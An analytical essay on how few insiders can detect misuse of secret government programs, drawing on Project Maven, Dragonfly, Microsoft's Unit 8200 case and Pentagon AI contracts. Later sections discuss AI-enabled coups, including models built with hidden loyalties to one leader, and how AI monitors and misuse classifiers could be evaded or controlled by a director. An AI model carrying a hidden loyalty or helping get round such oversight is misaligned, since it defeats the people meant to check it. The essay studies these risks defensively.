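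A hypothetical example shows how the obstacles combine. Suppose 50 people in an abusive program each see a troubling piece of information, ten of them interpret it correctly, and five of those ten report it. If each report has an independent 10% chance of stopping the abuse, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If five times as many people saw the information and responded at the same rates, there would be 25 reports and the chance would rise to 93%. With only the original five reports, but a 50% chance of success for each, it would be 97%.

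On these assumptions, it hardly matters whether a program reduces insiders' ignorance or improves the response. But if every report goes to the director who ordered the abuse, 25 reports will do no more good than five. Wider knowledge then helps only if some of the people who gain it can reach someone else with the power to act.

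## What can AI company staff see of classified use of their models?

Employees of a company that supplies a secret program don't work for the program's director. They can press their own managers to drop the contract, and the company doesn't need the director's permission to refuse to renew it. Staff at an AI company may therefore be able to get around a director who blocks every complaint, but only if someone at the company learns what the customer is doing.

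### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone video program. Google helped the military label objects in the footage, such as cars and buildings, according to PBS reporting quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026).

Google didn't announce the contract. Employees shared details of it on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and the technology site Gizmodo published the story on March 6. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses." By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. On June 1 Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in 2019. Six days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons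 and for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so nearly 5% of them signed the letter and about one in 7,000 resigned. The share who signed is above the 2% used earlier for the chance that an informed person objects, and the share who resigned is far below it. Signing a letter with thousands of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone in a compartment.

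Google had an unusually open culture in which staff could look up much of one another's work and argue about it on large mailing lists, so the news spread quickly once a few people objected. They still had a poor idea of the project's size. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told them the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails that leaked in June put it at $15 million or more and discussed growth to as much as $250 million a year.

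Nine Google engineers had meanwhile refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed one to compete for more sensitive government work, Bloomberg reported that June. The engineers objected to helping Google win military contracts, but an air gap also prevents the supplier's own staff, as well as spies, from observing how the customer uses the software.

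The protests changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's. Other companies took over the work, and the data analysis company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to find and select targets. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts.

### Dragonfly

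Google ran Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, much more like a compartmented program. Work began in the spring of 2017. When The Intercept revealed the project on August 1, 2018, only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it.

One engineer asked to work on Dragonfly wrote a memo explaining that the system would require users to log in, would track their location and would share the data with a Chinese partner company. When Google's leaders discovered that the memo was circulating, the personnel department told employees who had saved copies to delete them.

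Executives also restricted what some reviewers could see. Yonatan Zunger, who worked on Dragonfly's privacy review before leaving Google, said that managers shut members of the security and privacy teams out of important meetings. Google said it had consulted many privacy and security engineers.

About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter in August 2018 complaining that they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions about our work." Google's privacy reviewers may have done more than the letter to stop the project, Dragonfly. The Intercept reported that December that Dragonfly's engineers had been studying search queries from a Chinese website that Google owned, without the privacy team's knowledge. The team complained, the engineers lost access to the data, and work largely stalled. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had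 terminated the project.

The reviewers had the authority to object all along, so Google's secrecy delayed them more than it weakened them. If the program had been classified, a newspaper article might not have been enough, because officials could still have refused to show the reviewers the files.

Both projects are evidence of how company staff find out about work that some of them will oppose. Neither was misuse in the sense of a diverted or unlawful program, since the Pentagon had the authority to analyze drone video and Google never launched Dragonfly.

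### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft itself learned about its customer, the Israeli military, from journalists. Employees had been protesting against the company's contracts with the military since 2024, and Microsoft fired several of them. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, but it also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

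On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 to discuss moving intelligence material there. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

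Microsoft then hired outside lawyers to investigate. They examined Microsoft's accounts, internal documents and messages, but did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised customers privacy. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

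Some Microsoft staff may have guessed what the unit was storing. An intelligence source told the reporters that the company's engineers weren't supposed to know, but that the contents were fairly obvious when a customer ran out of space for audio files. The unit had stored about 11,500 terabytes by July 2025, enough for roughly 200 million hours of calls. Microsoft's billing system would have recorded that amount without anyone opening a file.

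The Israeli military says it worked with Microsoft under legally supervised agreements, and Microsoft's finding concerned its own terms of service. The case shows that a supplier may know little about a secret customer, whether or not the customer is breaking the law. It also suggests that a supplier can learn something from its own records if it has a reason to look.

### The Pentagon's AI contracts

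In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages.

Under the contracts, the companies could receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI from the Pentagon. In return, they would brief the Pentagon on their models and forecast the risks. Google would also describe how adversaries use AI. A few company employees would learn from the Pentagon's briefings, some of them classified, what the military wanted a model for, but not what an officer asked it on a particular day.

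A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company post engineers with military commands, including those in a theater of war, to help government staff use its system. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments, so this is only weak evidence that their contracts lack one.

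Outsiders can't be sure which terms are in force. In one of the released documents, the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause.

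On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed all "lawful operational use." She asked for the full text of the contracts and for any limits on domestic surveillance (Warren, 2026).

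These agreements are separate from GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the Pentagon's three million personnel access to commercial models. The portal's models are cleared for sensitive information but not for classified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's published figures on how many employees use AI are therefore weak evidence about classified use.

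### What Anthropic says it can see

In late 2024, Anthropic put Claude on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to the Secret level, and Claude was by public accounts the first large language model inside classified systems, according to Scientific American. In 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that only people who work in classified environments can use (announcement quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

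After the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage military systems, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads the company's public sector business, described its access in detail in a sworn statement in March 2026. He said Anthropic employees with security clearances helped adapt a version of Claude to the classified environment, and the company then delivered it to a cloud provider. The provider and military security reviewers inspect each new version before the customer switches to it.

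Ramasamy wrote that after delivering the model, Anthropic cannot control it or see what military users type into it (AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026)). He compared the company to a chef who cannot change a cake after serving it (quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary on the lawsuit). In April the company told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed technology and no "kill switch" (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)).

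Anthropic had a strong motive to stress how little access it had, because the government was accusing it of having too much. But it made the statement under oath, and the arrangement is what one would expect on a classified network. Prompts about classified operations are themselves classified, so sending them to uncleared company staff would be a leak.

Anthropic employees' security clearances therefore matter less than they seem to. The cleared employees learned something about the kind of work the model would do, but they probably lacked the need-to-know required to see the work itself.

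Anthropic's lack of access also weakened the limits it wanted. It asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had broken such a promise on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak. The company included the qualifier "to our knowledge" when it wrote that these two exceptions had not held back military use of its models.

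A written limit can still help when the supplier can't check whether it is followed. A military lawyer or contractor who sees a forbidden use can point to a clear rule without having to argue about whether the use is lawful.

### What OpenAI says it can see

OpenAI described a very different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand that the military be allowed to use its models for "all lawful purposes." It also said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions.

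OpenAI says the design of its Pentagon deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses these limits. The Pentagon reaches the model only through a cloud system that includes safety software run by OpenAI. This software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers by type and can flag forbidden ones. Engineers with clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop."

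That is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's, but OpenAI didn't say how many employees have clearances, which requests they can read, how long anyone keeps records or what happens after a classifier flags something. The answers may be in the blacked-out oversight section. A classifier can also miss misuse that doesn't show in a single request. An instruction to summarize 200 messages about a political meeting looks the same whether the people in them are foreign officials or American politicians, unless the messages reveal who they are.

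OpenAI revised the terms on March 2 to forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Staff would therefore learn nothing from the February arrangement about any work the NSA did with a model under a separate contract.

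Even a cleared OpenAI engineer who recognized misuse would have trouble telling the company. The engineer's manager might lack a clearance, and a chief executive with one might still have no need-to-know. OpenAI could truthfully say that its staff were in the loop while almost everyone who could decide to end the contract did not know about the misuse.

| Company | Staff with clearances | What the company can see of classified use |
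|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some, who adapted Claude | Neither prompts nor data, by its own account |
| OpenAI | Engineers and safety researchers | Enough to verify its limits, by its own account |
| Google | Presumably some, since its contract provides for classified briefings | Not public |
| xAI | Not public | Not public |

None of the companies has said publicly what billing or technical data it gets back from classified networks. Even simple totals could be informative, as Microsoft's were. If 1,000 analysts each made 50 requests a day, and each request used 2,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), they would use 100 million tokens a day, mostly during working hours. A system that sorted a million intercepted messages a day, at 500 tokens each, would use 500 million tokens, perhaps around the clock. A supplier that saw only these totals could probably tell that someone was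 processing text in bulk. It couldn't tell whose messages they were, and a lawful foreign intelligence program would produce the same numbers.

### When a supplier asks

A company can also try to learn about classified use by asking. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Scientific American reported that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and that the question alarmed the Pentagon.

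Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later swore that an Anthropic executive had "questioned the propriety" of using the company's software in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made officials worry Anthropic might disable the software. He didn't name the operation. Anthropic disputes that it objected, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a February 26 statement that the company had never raised objections to particular military operations. Officials who think a supplier shouldn't ask about operations can take a question to a contractor as an objection.

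Negotiations over a new contract broke down soon afterward, and in early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from military work. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month. She noted that the government's lawyer had cited the company's "questioning" and "raising concerns" as signs that it might become a saboteur, and she found nothing in the law to support this. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, she also found that Anthropic had not sought a role in operational decisions, apart from its two contractual limits and one executive's questions to a vendor.

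Michael's other main example was a December 2025 meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He considered this a demand for a veto over operations. Such a call would also have been one of the few ways for the company to learn about a sensitive use before it happened.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply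 chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Other suppliers can see how much business Anthropic lost because of the dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by September. Executives at those companies now have good reason not to ask a contractor about a particular operation.

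### The Minab strike

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed about 120 children on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that ran Claude. In the interview, Amodei called the school strike "a really terrible thing to happen." *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that, despite not knowing Claude's role, he said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

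Amodei's two statements are compatible because he was judging the kind of use, not the particular strike. He could know that Anthropic's policies allowed the military to use Claude for targeting with a human in charge, but not, from the company's own data, whether Claude had suggested the school, summarized an old report about it or had nothing to do with it. The company also couldn't see whether the person who approved the strike had time to check the target.

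Others have confirmed only that the military used Claude in the wider campaign. Defense officials confirmed this to The Washington Times (2026) in March, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used it for "target identification", among other purposes. The military presumably has records that would show whether Claude helped choose this target, and Palantir might too.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which supplies the targeting platform, said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

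All of these explanations describe error, and there is no public finding that anyone deliberately targeted the school or misused Claude. The strike is relevant because it was one of the war's most widely reported events, yet more than three months later the supplier's chief executive didn't know about his product's role in it. He would be even less likely to hear about a secret surveillance operation, because it wouldn't be visible to reporters and satellites as a destroyed school is, and the people whose messages a model had read might never find out.

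### The case against telling suppliers

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might interfere with a military operation. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during fighting if the company felt someone was crossing its "red lines" (Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). Michael said the department doesn't have to share its national security concerns with private companies.

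There are good reasons for this position. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a company that makes a fighter jet doesn't expect to approve the jet's missions. Each employee who learns about an operation might leak it, and AI companies employ many foreign citizens. The Pentagon called those at Anthropic a security risk. Companies might also use what they learn to win contracts or embarrass a rival.

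Anthropic accepts much of this. On March 5 Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military, not to any private company. During the negotiations Anthropic offered contract language disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions.

The Pentagon's fear of interference is a reason to deny a supplier control of a model, but someone can read a record of past use without being able to change the model. If OpenAI's description of its agreement with the Pentagon is accurate, the agreement suggests that the Pentagon accepts some forms of company monitoring. The risk of leaks is a reason to limit visibility as well as control, but this argument is stronger for operations still under way than for a general account, given months later, of the kinds of tasks a model has done.

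The Pentagon can also reply that officials, not suppliers, should detect misuse. Inspectors general, courts and congressional committees have legal authority that a company lacks. But this reply is less convincing because they lack the necessary information. Warren, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking for the contracts two months after the Pentagon announced them.

Even if a supplier could see more of how its models are used, its staff might not be told. Google's leaders knew about Dragonfly and kept it from most of the company. An executive who learns that a customer is misusing a model may also keep quiet to protect a contract worth $200 million.

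### What employees said in 2026

AI researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers were competing to replace it (LLMBase's *Justice Department defends Anthropic supply chain risk designation in court filing*). Some of the briefs warned that the government's measures would discourage open discussion of AI safety, a concern Judge Lin mentioned in her March ruling.

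In 2018, Google employees protested a particular project after colleagues described it to them. The researchers in 2026 defended a rival company's right to set limits, which they could do without knowing how the military used any model. No employee of the four companies is publicly known to have reported seeing deliberate misuse of a model on a classified network. Few employees can see such use, and those who can must keep it secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about whether misuse has occurred.

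## What changes when AI systems do the work of staff?

Compartments keep workers from learning what a program is for, but those workers can still compare notes, read about the program in a newspaper years later, or testify to investigators. If AI systems do those jobs instead, there are no workers who could later discover the program's purpose or testify about it.

Automation helps a misuser most with the jobs that are hardest to compartmentalize. The director who wanted to spy on the president's opponents had the most trouble with analysts, who couldn't judge messages without knowing who wrote them. An AI model can read the messages with the names attached and write the summaries. The director can also describe the whole task to the model, which avoids the mistakes people make when they don't know what they are building.

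Replacing people with AI systems also has risks for the director. Dismissing several hundred employees attracts attention, and former employees know what the program did before they left. Data centers still need technicians, and AI systems can leave detailed records of everything they do.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. The report describes three risk factors that could remove this check.

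One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. The researchers don't expect this by default, because many people would want AI systems to follow the law, but leaders can use their authority to push for obedience. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, including unethical ones that could later make a coup possible. In another, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put his directives first. His plan is public and officials resign in protest, but wide knowledge alone doesn't stop him.

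Another danger is that an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. In 2025, some researchers thought it would be very hard to build such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so would take a lot of technical effort. Once AI systems do the research, an executive could give that work to them, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. Only the loyalty has to stay secret, so even a well-known commercial product could carry it.

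The last risk factor, and the closest to compartmentalization, is exclusive access, in which a few leaders can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Exclusive access doesn't require secrecy, since everyone could know that only the president's office had a certain system. But secrecy would increase the office's advantage, because opponents can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. Leaders can also cite security as a respectable reason to keep other people out.

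| Risk factor | Does it depend on secrecy? | Who could still notice? |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | No | Almost anyone, but fewer people would have jobs from which to refuse |
| Hidden loyalties | Yes, about the loyalty itself | Auditors who can examine the model, its training data and its code |
| Exclusive access | Partly; secrecy makes the advantage greater | Staff and officials who lose access |

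The three can reinforce one another. In a fictional example set in 2030, the head of a centralized US project gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model, including the ones that run military equipment. No outside organization is skilled enough to detect the loyalty. By the end, he is the only person who knows about the plan, and he no longer has human researchers who might be helping without realizing it.

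Forethought acknowledges that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The leader also has to get through a period in which people still do much of the work and can see what is replacing them. Lesser abuses need much less automation. A director who wants to read politicians' messages needs only a model that can sort and summarize text, and such models already exist.

### Power that builds up inside a company

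Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only within the organization that built it.

An AI company's own research is one of the most valuable uses for its best model, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A better model speeds up the research, which produces a still better model, and the company pulls ahead of its rivals. It then has less reason to sell its best systems and more reason to hide how good they are. Some models might never be released. Outsiders would see only older products, so they might not notice how much power the company had gained until it could disrupt democratic institutions.

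Stix and colleagues mostly leave deliberate misuse aside, and nothing in their account requires anyone to break a law or plan a coup. But an executive who did plan a coup would benefit from the same lack of outside knowledge. Their argument relies more on incentives than on observed cases, and they note that the public knows little about internal deployment. They expect many of the same concerns to apply if a company merges with a government project.

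One proposal is to give staff different levels of access to the most advanced internal systems, based on need and possibly on security clearances. This need-to-know rule would reduce the number of people who could see how the systems were used. The proposal also includes an oversight board and a team that monitors internal use, which would partly offset that reduction.

### How much work AI did in 2026

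Three leading companies published measurements of automation in the autumn of 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person only supervised. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

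The ratings came from Claude. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind of task was. The 26% figure is therefore a rough estimate by a system that may misjudge its own work.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents did best at checking on training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models (summarized in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

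At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

| Company | What it measured | Result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work, August | Claude led 26% | Supervised that share and did more of the rest |
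| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours, October | Agents completed 46% unaided | Helped with the others or did them |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes, as reported in October | 88% needed a person | Steered or contributed |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each has a different denominator. At OpenAI, agents finished 46% of tasks alone, but a person may still have supervised that work, and someone presumably chose each task.

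### What the figures imply about witnesses

None of the three measurements shows how many people a company employs. A company can automate a quarter of its work and keep all its staff, or hire more. Automation may even give some employees a wider view, since an engineer who supervises ten agents could see more of a project than one who writes a single component.

The people who remain also tend to hold the jobs that matter most for recognizing misuse. OpenAI wrote in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning was only a tiny part of its agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

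However, each person now sees a smaller share of the work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labor, so people supplied about a quarter of the total hours, down from more than half before June.

Suppose a secret program with 500 staff replaces the same proportion of them, about three quarters, leaving 122. This assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's, which is often false. If all 122 recognize misuse and each has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is 91%, compared with the 10% calculated earlier for a group of five. Most of the protection is therefore lost late in automation, as the number of informed people falls from a hundred or so to a handful. Kokotajlo's "few dozen" is already within that range.

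Compartments make the loss come sooner as the number of staff falls. In the earlier example, where each person saw a tenth of the facts on average, about six of the 500 staff recognized the misuse, and the chance that nobody did was 0.2%. With 122 staff, fewer than two would recognize it on average, and the chance that nobody would is 21%.

According to OpenAI's September report, attendance also fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels declined too. This is weak evidence about misuse, because the questions were about broken experiments rather than suspicious ones. But people often learn what a neighboring team is doing while asking for help with something else, and such conversations can make staff much more likely to recognize misuse.

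Agents' success at checking training runs may matter for a similar reason. A person who watches those runs is well placed to notice one that nobody has explained.

All these measurements come from research at AI companies. No intelligence agency or military has published comparable ones, and staff there do different work under different rules. The figures show that automation can advance quickly, since Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but nobody can infer from them how many human witnesses remain in a classified program.

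### What can an AI system recognize?

An AI system that takes over a person's job might also take over their role as a witness. It has no career to protect, and it may know the relevant law better than most engineers do. But it usually sees only what its user provides, so it can be in the same position as an employee in a narrow compartment.

Forethought notes that some misuse becomes apparent only across many sessions. Some of it also resembles lawful work, such as lobbying or looking for software flaws in order to fix them. A model that sees only one request may be unable to tell which purpose it serves, and may not know enough about the user's authority to judge whether the request is legal.

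False information can also keep a model from recognizing misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic described four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet and, in some of them, attacked real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the false description was an accident and that the models believed it. Officers whose first briefing included a flying saucer were in much the same position. Four cases can't establish how often models detect a false description, but they do show that a capable model can miss one.

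### Refusing and raising the alarm

A model that recognizes misuse could refuse to help. If its developer trained it well, every copy might refuse, which no human workforce would do. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so having more of them adds little protection. If 500 people each have an independent 2% chance of objecting, at least one objection is nearly certain, but if 500 copies share a disposition that has a 2% chance of leading them to object, the chance of any objection stays at about 2%.

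Whether an AI system refuses also depends on which version of the model is used. Developers often keep internal versions without the usual safeguards, and a powerful customer can ask for a model that seldom refuses, as the Pentagon did in the document that OpenAI calls a draft. A log may be the only trace of an AI system's refusal, whereas a human employee who refuses an order remembers it and may describe it to an inspector years later.

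The model could instead alert someone. AI companies already act on warning signs in conversations, but people decide whether to act. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks in 2026. One allegedly said he had bought a rifle and meant to kill the company's chief executive. He later told a newspaper he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested him. Brinsa notes that Anthropic has not published a threshold for such reports.

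In those cases the company had no reason to protect the users. In a secret program, an alert would probably go first to security staff who worked for the director, and they would decide whether anyone else heard about it.

Letting a model contact outside overseers directly would avoid that obstacle, but the model might accuse someone by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company found that these and similar mistakes had minimal real-world impact. A mistaken accusation sent outside a classified network could do more harm, because it might expose a lawful operation as well as implicate an innocent person.

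### Reading logs that no person could read

AI may be more useful as a reviewer of other systems' records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find its four incidents. A person spending five minutes on each transcript would need about 20,000 working years to read them all. Even so, one incident from January went undiscovered until August, by which time the company knew what kind of event it was looking for.

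Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Software screened each action before an agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, as Soni reports. A second system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网. These systems check whether agents are doing something dangerous, and might not stop or flag an improper task that an executive had authorized.

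Anthropic also has Claude look for misuse by customers. After each response, an added instruction prompts the model to report whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm it was and how urgently a person should review it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The method revealed large-scale misuse that others had missed. But the comparison is with another AI classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both overlooked.

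A system that wrongly flags 1% of lawful requests still produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 analysts each make 50 requests a day, and one of them uses half of those requests to spy on politicians. If the system performs as well as it did in Anthropic's test, it flags about 20 of the 25 improper requests and about 500 lawful ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct.

Grouping the flags by user makes them far more informative. The abusive analyst gets about 20 a day, while the others average one every two days. If overseers look only at people with five or more flags in a day, they catch the abuser and wrongly investigate an honest analyst about once a week. Anthropic similarly groups its flags by customer organization every night so it can see patterns that no single conversation contains, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

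This assumes that errors are spread randomly across analysts. But an analyst whose lawful job involves weapons or political violence might trigger the system every day. Forethought therefore recommends that reviewers also see each user's role and duties. Political spying may be harder to detect than the kinds of misuse AI companies usually look for, because the text of a request to summarize messages can be ordinary.

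A reviewing system could also have access to every compartment. In the earlier example of five compartments, no employee saw enough facts to recognize misuse, but such a system would have the facts from all five. It could then alert an inspector that something looked unlawful without revealing the secrets to the staff. This access would also make the system a valuable target for spies, since breaking into it would expose every compartment.

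### Who controls the reviewing system?

A director who controls the reviewing system can switch it off, choose who receives its warnings, or use it to monitor the staff. Software that can detect an analyst making odd requests can also detect an employee searching for evidence of misuse, and it would do so faster than any security officer. A director who wanted to hide misuse could therefore use the system, which was built to replace lost witnesses, to find the remaining ones.

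Using the same model as both worker and reviewer is another weakness, because two copies may miss the same things. If someone has given the model a hidden loyalty, its reviews could be false in the cases that matter. A reviewer model from a different company would reduce this risk, but a secret program would then have to trust a second supplier.

Suppliers have begun to offer monitoring that lets them keep less of the customer's data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service for businesses, in public testing since November, that detects misuse while Anthropic retains none of the data. An intelligence agency might accept this more readily than letting a company store its secrets. But if only the agency keeps the records, its director may be able to delete them. Investigators who arrived years later, as they did for CHAOS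 and Stellar Wind, might then find no files and few people to interview.

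## Can a project guard its secrets and still let enough people see its purposes?

An agency can keep its director from deleting an AI system's records by giving copies to people the director doesn't control, but each copy is one more thing for a spy to steal. How serious this conflict is depends on which records people need to recognize misuse, and these are generally not the ones a spy would most want.

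### What a thief wants and what a witness needs

An employee of a secret project who got hold of its model weights couldn't learn from them who was using the model or why. She might learn within minutes from a list of last month's users and tasks that someone was using the model to read politicians' messages. The list would hardly help a foreign laboratory build its own model.

| What the project knows | Value to a thief | Value for recognizing misuse |
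|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | Low for most staff, but high for auditors looking for hidden loyalties |
| Algorithmic secrets | High | Low, except for code and data that could create a hidden loyalty |
| What the model can do | Moderate | Moderate, because it shows which abuses are possible |
| The document stating how the model should behave | Low | High, because it shows whom the model obeys |
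| Records of who uses the model and for what | Low for building models, very high for spying on operations | Very high |
| How the project divides its computing power | Moderate, because it reveals research strategy | Moderate, because it can reveal large hidden projects |

*AI Integrity* (2026) explains that auditors may need the weights because they can look for a hidden loyalty by searching the weights for malicious patterns, as well as by testing how the model behaves. Forethought suggests a simpler check that many other people could make. Right after training, the project computes a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and stores it in several safe places. The fingerprint is useless to a thief, but it can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when training ended.

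A model spec is a document that states how a model should behave. If it told the model to put one official's orders ahead of the law, anyone who read it could recognize the danger. But a director could write a harmless spec and train the model differently, so Forethought also wants projects to publish how well their models follow their specs.

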